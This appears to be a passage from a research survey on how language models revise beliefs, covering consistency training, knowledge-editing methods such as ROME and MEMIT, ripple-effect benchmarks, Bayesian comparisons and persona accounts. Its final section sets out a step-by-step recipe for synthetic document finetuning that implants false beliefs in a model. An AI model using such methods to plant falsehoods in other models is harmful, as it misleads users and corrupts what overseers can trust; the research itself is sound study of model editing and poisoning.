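- Reminding the model of a correct seed answer raises its average probability of answering *q* correctly from *a* to at least *a*/*p*\*.

After training, the model's probability of answering *q* correctly is an average over all possible seeds. The correct seeds contribute at least *p*\* × *a*/*p*\* = *a* to this average, and the wrong seeds contribute zero or more, so the model does at least as well as before.

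The guarantee depends on the seeds being mostly correct. If 80 percent of them are, and the model answers *q* correctly 40 percent of the time, a correct reminder has to raise that to only 50 percent. If 30 percent are correct, the reminder would have to raise it to 133 percent, which is impossible, so the proposition no longer applies. Akyürek and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that frequent questions are more likely to get correct answers, but they acknowledge TruthfulQA as evidence to the contrary. Popular misconceptions are repeated often even though they are false. The proposition also doesn't address consistency itself, because it covers a version of the method without the consistency check.

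*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* has a more general result with a similar limit. Coherence gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy when the model it starts from closely matches the process that produced the correct answers. But accuracy here means agreement with answers drawn from that process, so if the process is people writing on the internet, a model that repeats their misconceptions counts as accurate. In the experiments, too much optimisation could also reduce accuracy. On maths problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 46 percent, so many runs had lost part of what they gained.

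Philosophers have debated the same question about human beliefs for much longer. The traditional objection to treating coherence as a sign of truth is that a well-constructed novel is coherent too. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), used probability to make this objection precise. They proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, even with other relevant factors held equal. Olsson also stressed that agreement counts as evidence only if the sources are independent and each is at least somewhat reliable. When two witnesses name the same suspect, their agreement doesn't make the accusation more credible if one copied the other or if neither knows anything.

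By this standard, agreement among a model's answers about its own beliefs is weak evidence, because the answers all come from the same network and largely from the same training text. When a model derives "most of the brain goes unused" from the ten percent claim and then finds both plausible, the second judgement may only repeat the first. Agreement is better evidence when errors are unlikely to match, as in maths. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* reports that when GPT-5 wrote deliberately misleading solutions to hard maths problems, a very small model found them more plausible than the honest ones, but the misleading ones were less consistent with one another. Checking for consistency is less likely to catch a popular misconception, because the errors match, as they did under Krestnikov's single false rule.

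Information from outside the model can correct errors that self-agreement would preserve. In a brief trial, Kassner and colleagues let a person correct BeliefBank's mistakes after the first tenth of the questions, which meant changing about six beliefs on average. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrections alone would explain, because the solver had used the corrected beliefs to fix others. If the person had confidently entered six errors instead, the solver would have used those to change other beliefs too.

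## Editing a single fact: the RippleEdits benchmark and what explains its results

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answer about one chosen fact and aims to leave the rest of the model alone, whereas consistency training adjusts many answers so that they agree. Editing is meant to correct errors and update old information, but researchers often test it on invented falsehoods, which a model cannot have learned beforehand. These tests also serve as experiments on how a falsehood spreads through logical connections, because researchers insert a false claim and then check which other beliefs change with it.

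Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

### How a local edit works

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it after first looking for the place where a model retrieves a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the subject's name inside the network, so the model often failed to answer "Seattle". In each test, they then restored the original activity at a single point to see whether the answer came back. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the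 subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Much of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of the network that process each word separately. ROME treats one of these blocks as a lookup table. A pattern of activity that stands for the subject (the key) goes in, and a pattern that stands for what the model knows about the subject (the value) comes out. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

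1. Record the key, by averaging the block's activity over about 50 short texts that end with "Space Needle".
2. Search for a value that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as the same sort of thing.
3. Change the block's weight matrix *W* to a new matrix *W*′ for which *W*′ × key = new value, while disturbing the output for other keys as little as possible.

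None of these steps involves the model's other beliefs about Seattle or Paris. The key belongs to the subject, so the edit mainly affects what the model retrieves when it reads "Space Needle". A question about Paris's landmarks has a different key, so the edit may not affect the answer.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applies the same idea to thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it divides the change among six layers. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and 89.7 percent when the question was reworded. When ROME edited the same facts one after another, GPT-J gave the new answer only 21.0 percent of the time.

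### RippleEdits

A model that correctly answers reworded questions about a new fact has learned more than a single sentence, but it may not have accepted what follows from that fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether it has. The benchmark contains 4,000 edits, although the abstract gives 5,000. Half insert true facts that were recent at the time, a quarter insert falsehoods about randomly chosen subjects, and a quarter insert falsehoods about popular ones. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions under six criteria. In the running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

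| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince. | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's. | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe. | 39.1% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling. | 97.6% |
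| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person. | 39.1% |

The scores are averages over the three groups of edits. Cohen and colleagues counted only cases where the model reproduced the edited fact and the question relied on facts it could already recall, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures.

The models reliably applied an edit to the subject's other names, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every test, but seldom extended it further. The preservation score is not very reliable, because the benchmark has only about one preservation question for every two edits. MEMIT's preservation score on GPT-2 XL was 20 percent for one group of edits and 100 percent for the others. ROME's results on GPT-2 XL were very similar to MEMIT's. A third method, MEND, trains a second network to turn an edit into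 a change of weights. It did better on logical generalisation, at 39.1 percent, but scored only 17.0 and 13.6 percent on the two kinds of compositionality. Larger models scored higher, but the average for weight editing stayed between 38 and 66 percent.

Falsehoods about popular subjects were the hardest to spread. When ROME edited GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. An AGM agent would have more beliefs to adjust for a famous person and would adjust them all, but GPT-J adjusted a much smaller share of the beliefs tested.

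The model also failed in ways other than keeping its old beliefs. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers that LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave after ROME edits. The model repeated its pre-edit answer in 20.5 percent of cases, produced something like "unknown" in 45 percent, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5 percent. The "unknown" answers resemble contraction, since the model had lost the old answer without adopting the new one.

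The relation specificity scores also suggest damage, though the example is not clear-cut. Siblings usually share a mother, so giving Prince a new sibling puts pressure on the model's beliefs about both siblings' mothers. Cohen and colleagues require the belief about Prince's mother to stay the same, whereas in AGM the entrenchment ordering determines whether it does.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. GPT-3's average score on each of the three groups of edits was between 78 and 90 percent. On two of those groups, however, it answered only about a third of the logical generalisation questions correctly, partly because it often declined to answer.

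So a model can often infer the consequences of a false claim when the claim is in its prompt. This doesn't mean the model believes the claim, because the prompt introduces it only as a supposition, which lasts no longer than the conversation.

### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of reasoning. One question asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. The true chain runs from Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. GPT-J already stores the fact that Watt worked for the university, so its answer should become Beijing.

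| GPT-J | Recalls the edited fact | Answers the multi-hop question | The same, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The scoring was generous, since a question counted as correct if the model answered any of its three wordings correctly. Even before any edit, GPT-J missed most of the answers, although Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which it could recall every link. After ROME edits, it could recall every link of the new chain, edited or not, in 84.6 percent of cases, but it gave the correct final answer in 7.4 percent. Step-by-step reasoning helped because the model then wrote out the edited fact and could use it like a fact in a prompt.

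Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a separate list. The model breaks the question into parts, answers each part, and checks each answer against the list. GPT-J answered 38.9 percent of the questions correctly this way. In *RippleCOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) put the new fact in the prompt with worked examples of similar reasoning, and GPT-J reached 81.7 percent. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, which probably made the test easier. The plain "Imagine that" prompt was less dependable in their tests, scoring 26.1 percent on RippleEdits with GPT-J, against 48.4 percent for ROME.

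### What newer editors have changed

By 2026, editors were scoring higher on RippleEdits, largely by avoiding the original problem of making a single edit spread to related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten editing methods on the popular subset. ROME on GPT-J scored 52.6 percent on logical generalisation, where Cohen and colleagues had measured 5.5 percent for the same editor, model and subset. The two tests differ in several details. Most importantly, Huang and colleagues gave every editor a set of related facts to write in along with the main one, so much of the apparent spread is direct editing.

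*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which MEMIT edited two newer models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, one fact at a time, without receiving the related facts. Among successful edits, LLaMA-3 scored 19 percent on logical generalisation and Qwen2.5 scored 6 percent. LLaMA-3 scored 58.3 percent in Huang and colleagues' comparison, where MEMIT also received the related facts. Using newer models has therefore done little by itself to make a single edit spread.

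Huang and colleagues' own editor, JNO, plans together which facts should change and which should stay. It rejects an edit if the plan fails a check, which happened with 3.7 percent of requests. On LLaMA-3, JNO scored 72.1 percent on logical generalisation and 72.4 percent on relation specificity. AlphaEdit, which restricts the weight change to have no effect on a sample of existing keys, scored 60.5 and 55.7 percent. Both methods wrote in the main fact more than 96 percent of the time, so the gap between success on the main fact and success on its consequences has narrowed but remains wide.

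Edited models still struggle with multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that both weight edits and prompt edits usually succeed on the fact itself but do much worse on these questions, especially in smaller models. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that repeating a ROME edit in another layer raised accuracy on two-hop questions by at least 15.5 points, but made the model somewhat worse at preserving facts that should have stayed the same. A plausible reason for the gain is that the model has to identify the middle link before it can look up a fact about it. By then the computation may have passed the layer that holds the edit, but a second copy in a later layer would still be usable.

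*CRANE* (2026) points out that existing editors were designed for models that answer directly, not for those that first write out long chains of reasoning. Reasoning could help a model connect the edited fact to other facts, as it did slightly for GPT-J, but it could also lead the model to recall a truth that contradicts the edit.

### Gradient similarity

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed GradSim, a measure of which facts an edit will affect. A fact's gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make the model more likely to state that fact. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

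The idea follows from a standard approximation. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of two facts. If training takes a small step of size η along *g*₁, the probability of the second answer changes by about

η × |*g*₁| × |*g*₂| × GradSim

A positive similarity means that strengthening one fact also strengthens the other, whatever the two facts are about. ROME and MEMIT don't take a single small step along a gradient, so the formula only roughly predicts their effects.

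Qin and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B on RippleEdits and found correlations of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well an edit carried over to related facts. Their data points form two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, and a gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. They don't claim that similar gradients cause the spread.

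Three kinds of failure show how far the measure departs from logic. Each example starts from an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen.

- *Negation.* The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the claim and its negation were very similar, so the edit strengthened both.
- *Over-rippling.* Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model may answer "Syria". For that question, the gradient of the wrong answer "Syria" was closer to the edit than that of the right answer, "Arabic".
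- *Other languages.* When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in English or Chinese and asked about the fact in the other language, the edit mostly failed to carry over. The similarities were close to zero.

The abstract attributes all three failures to low similarity, but the negation result depends on high similarity. The model had linked a name to a word more firmly than it had learned what the sentence asserts, as with the invented dentist in the Negation Neglect experiments.

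AGM predicts a different pattern, partly for a mathematical reason. "The Space Needle is in Paris" implies "the Space Needle is in France", so an agent that accepts the first must accept the second. But an agent that accepts only that it is in France should leave the city open. GradSim gives a pair of facts the same score in either order, and a symmetric score can't represent a one-way implication.

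Gradient similarity also differs from implication in that it isn't necessarily transitive. If the gradients of facts A and B are 45 degrees apart, and so are those of B and C, each pair has a similarity of about 0.71, but the gradients of A and C can still be at right angles, with a similarity of 0. An edit to A could then change B and leave C untouched, even if A implies B and B implies C. This may partly explain why multi-hop questions are so hard for edited models.

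Later work has refined the measure and broadly supports the earlier findings. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) compares facts by the model's internal activations. Its rankings matched the observed ripple effects better than gradient-based rankings did, improving rank correlation by an average of 62.2 percent. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits tend to disturb facts with similar internal representations, including some with no factual link to the edit. Huang and colleagues found that facts which should stay the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. Across five editors on GPT-J, an average of 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did, but so did 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same. These results are all correlational, but together they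 suggest that an edit spreads according to how the model stores its facts, which only partly matches the logical connections between them.

### Teaching facts by finetuning

Editing a few layers might be an unusually poor way to teach a model something. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) instead used ordinary finetuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. In nearly 4,000 experiments, they varied the number and kind of facts, the format of the training text and the type of question. They invented facts that didn't conflict with anything the models were likely to know.

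Finetuned models could often answer direct questions about the new facts, especially after training on questions and answers. They were much worse at reasoning with the facts. In one example, a model learns that a diplomat named Brenton Browder met 107 Australian parliamentarians. It must then suggest how many meetings another High Commissioner might aim for in a four-year term, and the intended answer uses Browder's total as a guide. Training on worked examples of this kind produced the highest scores on reasoning questions, but those scores were still low, and the models did worse on direct questions.

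Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab kept only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the facts were in its prompt, so the model could do the reasoning. The comparison with finetuning somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a fact in the prompt is also a hint that the fact is relevant, and a finetuned model has to recall Browder without that hint.

Much of the failure of edited falsehoods to spread seems to happen when the model doesn't combine the new fact with the others it needs, before more entrenched truths could hold the falsehood back. The Gemini models had no such truths to overcome, and still made little use of what they had learned.

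### What would make an edit spread

A local edit therefore usually leaves a falsehood isolated and the model inconsistent. If someone used ROME to insert the claim that people use ten percent of their brains, the model would probably repeat it under many wordings and still explain that scans show activity throughout the brain, because nothing in the edit connects the two. In the worked example's terms, *f* would be in one fragment and *b*, *c* and *e* in another.

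Writing a claim's consequences into the model too can make the claim spread. *ChainEdit* (2025) derives them with logical rules, JNO uses a similar procedure, and Deductive Closure Training has the model generate them, which raised its MQuAKE scores well above those from finetuning on the new facts alone. But a person or a rule then has to determine which consequences to include and which truths to give up. For the brain claim, the model could either stop treating scans as accurate or change its beliefs about what they show. The editor therefore supplies the entrenchment ordering from outside the model, and people dispute which choice is right.

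Another way is to show the model the claim whenever it might matter, through a prompt or a stored list, and let the model reason from it. This produces the most spread in many of these tests, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect lasts only as long as the claim keeps appearing.

Consistency pressure after the edit would force the model to compare *f* with the truths it contradicts. A freshly edited *f* has few or no beliefs that depend on it, so under additive scoring the pressure should remove *f* more often than it spreads it, unless the developers fix *f* as true or first give it supporting beliefs.

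## An edited model compared with an ideal Bayesian reasoner

Ripple benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, which suits consequences that follow for certain. But most consequences of a new belief are only probable. For example, learning that someone studied architecture instead of law makes it more likely, but not certain, that they are an architect. Bayesian probability theory specifies exactly how much each credence should change, so researchers can measure how far an edited model's credences are from those values. The theory also provides a version of displacement that requires only degrees of belief, not an entrenchment ordering.

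### Displacement in degrees of belief

A Bayesian reasoner divides its credence among possible worlds. When it receives evidence, it multiplies its credence in each world by how probable the evidence is in that world, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

In the brain example, suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.99 in *f*, the ten percent claim, and 0.9 in *b*, the claim that scans are accurate. It treats the two as independent. The finding *e*, that scans show activity throughout the brain, is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

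| World | Before learning *e* | Multiplied by the probability of *e* | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* true, *b* true | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| *f* true, *b* false | 0.099 | 0.0495 | 0.908 |
| *f* false, *b* true | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.083 |
| *f* false, *b* false | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |

The reasoner's credence in the false claim falls only from 0.99 to about 0.91, while its credence that scans are accurate drops from 0.9 to about 0.08. Scans can reliably locate seizures only if they are accurate, so the reasoner's credence that they can do so is at most about 0.08 too. If the reasoner had started with a credence of 0.5 in the false claim, the same finding would have lowered that credence to about 0.09 and left its credence in accurate scans at about 0.82.

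With *p* for the starting credence in *f* and *q* for that in *b*, the general result is

P(*f* | *e*) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

P(*b* | *e*) = *q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)

The belief that starts with the higher credence also ends with the higher credence. If both start at 0.9, both end at about 0.47, and the reasoner no longer believes either.

Independent support for *b* can reverse the outcome. Suppose the reasoner also learns of many operations in which surgeons found the seizure where the scan had indicated, and that this record is 100 times more probable if scans are accurate. Even if its credence in *f* started at 0.99, the reasoner ends with about 0.10 in *f* and 0.90 in *b*. It reaches the same credences whether it learns of the operations before or after *e*, whereas under screened revision the order could determine which true belief survived.

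### Why certainty is different

If the reasoner starts with a credence of exactly 1 in *f*, every world in which *f* is false has a credence of 0. Multiplying 0 by the probability of any evidence still gives 0, so nothing the reasoner could learn will lower its credence in *f*. Learning *e* then lowers its credence in *b* to 0, which makes it certain of a second falsehood, that scans are inaccurate. It can't revise that belief either, even after learning of the surgical record. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, a precaution known as Cromwell's rule.

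A language model's output probabilities never quite reach 1, because the function that produces them gives every possible next word some probability, but they can get close enough that the difference matters little. With *f* at 0.9999 and *b* at 0.9, *b* would become more probable than *f* only if the surgical record were more than 1,100 times more likely when scans are accurate than when they are not.

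### An artificial world with known probabilities

This calculation is impossible for an ordinary language model because nobody knows exactly what its training text supports. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a small world where it is possible. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and set up five pairs of properties in which the first affects the second. For instance, place of education affects occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship.

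Hase and colleagues generated 2.4 million sentences covering 100,000 facts, a total of 204 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The text is deliberately noisy. Each fact has ten plain sentences in the style of "Arthur Green occupation architect", at least six of which give the correct answer. Other sentences label claims true or false, or join them with "and", "or" and "not". They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this text from scratch, and it memorised more than 90 percent of the facts.

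The ideal reasoner reads the same text and mostly counts. Its credence that a person attended a given school is the number of sentences saying so, plus one, divided by the sum of these figures for all schools. For occupation, it averages over the schools the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The ideal Bayesian reasoner treats an edit as just enough new sentences to raise its credence in the new fact to at least 0.95. Suppose there are only three schools, and of ten sentences about a person, six name the first school, four name the second and none name the third. The reasoner's credence that the person attended the third school starts at 1/13, and the edit must count as 227 sentences to raise it to 0.95. If 70 percent of that school's graduates become politicians, against 10 percent from the other two, the credence that this person is a politician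 should rise from about 0.15 to 0.67.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model by finetuning it with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the existing weights. They restricted LoRA to changes much like those that ROME makes. In 40 steps, the model learned to complete a phrase such as "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new school.

### How far the edited model missed

The most informative cases are those where the ideal reasoner changes its answer about a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation. In the results below, agreement means the model's top answer matches the ideal reasoner's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

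| Question | Agreement before edit | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited property, for another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent property, for another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edit changed the targeted fact and left other subjects alone, but it almost never changed the dependent fact. The drop from 97 to 1 percent probably occurred because the model kept its old answer while the right answer changed, not because the edit destroyed anything. Across all the test cases, including many where the dependent answer should stay the same, agreement on it fell from 93 to 76 percent.

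Hase and colleagues also compared the probability that the model gives a sentence a particular completion with the probability that it labels the completed sentence true. These should match, but editing widened the average gap from 0.38 to 0.53 in the cases above. In the Coates example, the model gave the new school with high confidence but did not accept the statement that Coates went there. The gap also grew, from 0.33 to 0.54, when the edit corrected a fact the model had failed to learn, so the falsity of the new claim wasn't the cause. Tests with "not", "and" and "or" showed errors of 0.21 to 0.34 both before and after editing. The model seems never to have learned what those words mean, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

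The ideal reasoner is open to question as a standard. After the edit, it decides that Coates was probably a politician and not a Hollywood producer. Its formula uses only the school and the careers of other graduates, and ignores any sentences that state the person's own occupation. That is reasonable in a world where the researchers generated occupations from schools. But a biographer who had read several times that Coates was a producer would hardly change their mind on learning that Coates went to a different college. A model that keeps the old occupation may therefore be giving sensible weight to direct statements. This does not justify a model completing a sentence confidently and then failing to call it true.

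One explanation for the poor results is that the model had never learned to revise beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that pretraining uses a fixed body of text, so a model never has to adjust to new information. A few more steps of next-word training may not amount to revision. Hofweber and colleagues similarly note that an edit changes a model from outside and is not the model's own response to evidence, but they argue that norms of coherence still apply to the resulting state.

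### Later comparisons with Bayesian updating

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment on a larger model. Later studies still compare models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, but they mostly supply the evidence in a prompt. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that don't reason step by step fail to update accurately, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the right answer. The stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but beliefs elicited in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability.

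Training can teach a model something like Bayesian updating, at least in a task that involves no entrenched falsehood. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer over five rounds. One version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another on the user's actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84 percent of the time and the second 69 percent, while the original model was close to chance. Measuring agreement with the assistant favours the version trained to imitate it, but that version's internal beliefs about the user, as measured by probes, were also closer to the correct ones.

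Editing can also damage a model's handling of evidence. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and then tested it on facts that none of the edits had touched. Editing with a cautious form of LoRA did not change the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But when the model had to answer from a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, its accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. Editing with MEMIT lowered it to 45 percent. In a separate test where a document contradicted the model's memory, the LoRA edits made the model more likely to keep its remembered answer, while the MEMIT edits made it more likely to accept the document's. In Bayesian terms, the edits changed how much weight the model gave to evidence, which could affect later attempts to correct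 a falsehood.

### When nobody knows the right revision

Outside an artificial world, it may be unclear what an edited model should believe. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with model editing, and four of them apply directly to a falsehood that training makes a model keep.

The right response to evidence depends on background beliefs. The two reasoners above, who started with credences of 0.99 and 0.5 in the ten percent claim, drew opposite conclusions from the same scans, and neither made a mistake. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple supports it. If the apple is the only object the observer hadn't yet seen, and all the ravens so far were black, it proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, it adds almost no support. A tester who sees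 a model dismiss brain scans therefore can't tell whether it is reasoning badly or reasoning well from a false belief, unless the tester has first measured its other beliefs.

New information can also fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian or both something else. Similarly, a model that accepts *f* can give up either the belief that scans are accurate or the belief that there is activity throughout the brain. Suppose its credences in *b* and *e* are independent, at 0.9 and 0.95. When it accepts *f*, it rules out the worlds where both are true and keeps the others in proportion. Its credence in *b* then falls to 0.31, and its credence in *e* to 0.66. If *e* had started at 0.85 instead, *b* would have ended at 0.57 and *e* at 0.36. So a small difference in one starting credence determines which truth the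 model loses, and a benchmark with a single answer key would mark one of these revisions wrong.

The third problem is complete corrigibility, meaning that a model accepts any change its developers make to its beliefs. Hase and colleagues want to test editing methods on core beliefs, because those are the hardest to change. But if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear what else would be true, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. Nobody can list all the consequences, so nobody can grade the edited model. The falsehoods likely to displace the most other beliefs are therefore the hardest to study. A completely corrigible model would also accept a falsehood and later accept its correction.

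Finally, keeping beliefs coherent takes computation. Hase and colleagues note that an AI system with tasks to complete should probably treat a puzzling observation as a person does, by thinking about it for a while and then moving on. They also complain that comparisons of editing methods don't hold computing time equal. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) relates the computation needed to how many beliefs a check considers at once. Checks on small groups of a fixed size are manageable, but checking a whole set of credences for coherence is NP-complete. For example, credences of 0.9 in each of *f*, *b* and *e* are incoherent because coherent credences in the three can add up to at most 2, but a model that compared only pairs would find nothing wrong.

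### One believer or many

All of this assumes that the model has a single set of beliefs to revise. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained on many people's text has no beliefs of its own and only represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of claims, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other.

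A small network trained on the articles learned to distinguish the types of author. Of the articles it wrote, 31 percent fitted the first group, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. A probe could identify the author type halfway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. Although the network as a whole had no consistent view, it wrote in keeping with the first group's beliefs 89 percent of the time when Andreas started it in the average state for that group.

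Dragonevskiy proves that perfect training produces the same result. Suppose two authors write equally often about the brain, and only one believes the ten percent claim. The believer wrote nine tenths of the chatty text, and the sceptic wrote nine tenths of the clinical text. A model that predicts this text perfectly has a credence of 0.9 in the claim when the question is chatty and 0.1 when it is clinical. A bettor could buy a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true for 10 cents in the clinical style, sell it for 90 cents in the chatty style, and make 80 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data and larger models don't help, because style is evidence about who wrote the text, though not about the brain.

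Dragonevskiy also trained models to avoid losing bets of this kind, which is a form of consistency pressure. When the training included a term for calibration, the models became more coherent without losing accuracy. However, a 7-billion-parameter model that was nearly perfectly coherent was also almost totally confident on most questions. The Bayesian calculation suggests why that could be dangerous, since a coherent reasoner that is nearly certain of a falsehood must assign little probability to the truths that conflict with it.

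If a model simulates many authors, an edit made without context could change the beliefs of only some of them. Hase and colleagues suggest this as one reason edits fail to carry over to new contexts. This explanation fits their own testbed poorly, though, because the errors in that corpus came from random sampling, not from authors with different views.

In the main reply, Hofweber and colleagues argue that training for truthfulness can give a model beliefs of its own. Hase and colleagues accept that it might, but say that nobody knows how far current training achieves this. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a position in between. They think the underlying model remains a simulator, and that later training mainly shapes one character, the Assistant, who has beliefs. *The Assistant Axis* supports part of this view with evidence that models normally stay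 close to such an identity but can drift from it.

On this view, training a model to assert the ten percent claim is also evidence about what the Assistant is like. People who repeat that claim may be more likely to believe other myths about the brain, so the Assistant could adopt those myths even if they don't follow logically from the claim. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

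They also compare a model's mistakes to those of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. A tester could ask a model about the brain first as its usual Assistant and then while it plays a neurologist. If only the Assistant repeats the ten percent claim, the model still has the truth available and the falsehood belongs to that one character. If the neurologist repeats it too, the model may have lost the truth, or it may have learned to make every character repeat the claim.

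## False facts taught through thousands of documents

A small edit to a model's weights changes one answer, but the model seldom works out the consequences. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat the claim as true and discuss what follows from it. Researchers had already used SDF to give models false beliefs about their own situation and study how the models acted on them. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) describes the procedure and tests how thoroughly models believe the false claims. These include that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of its square.

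### From one description to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues extended this work in *Believe It or Not*. Their version has six steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences.
2. Summarise it as a list of key facts.
3. Have a language model suggest types of document that might mention each fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type.
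4. Have the model write the documents.
5. Have it criticise and revise each one.
6. Add an equal number of ordinary web pages and finetune the target model on the whole collection, as if it were more pretraining text.

Each synthetic document also begins with a short marker, which the target model doesn't learn to predict. The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

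At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents come to 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Models usually come to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though less plausible claims need more. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) used the same method with a few changes for their own purposes.

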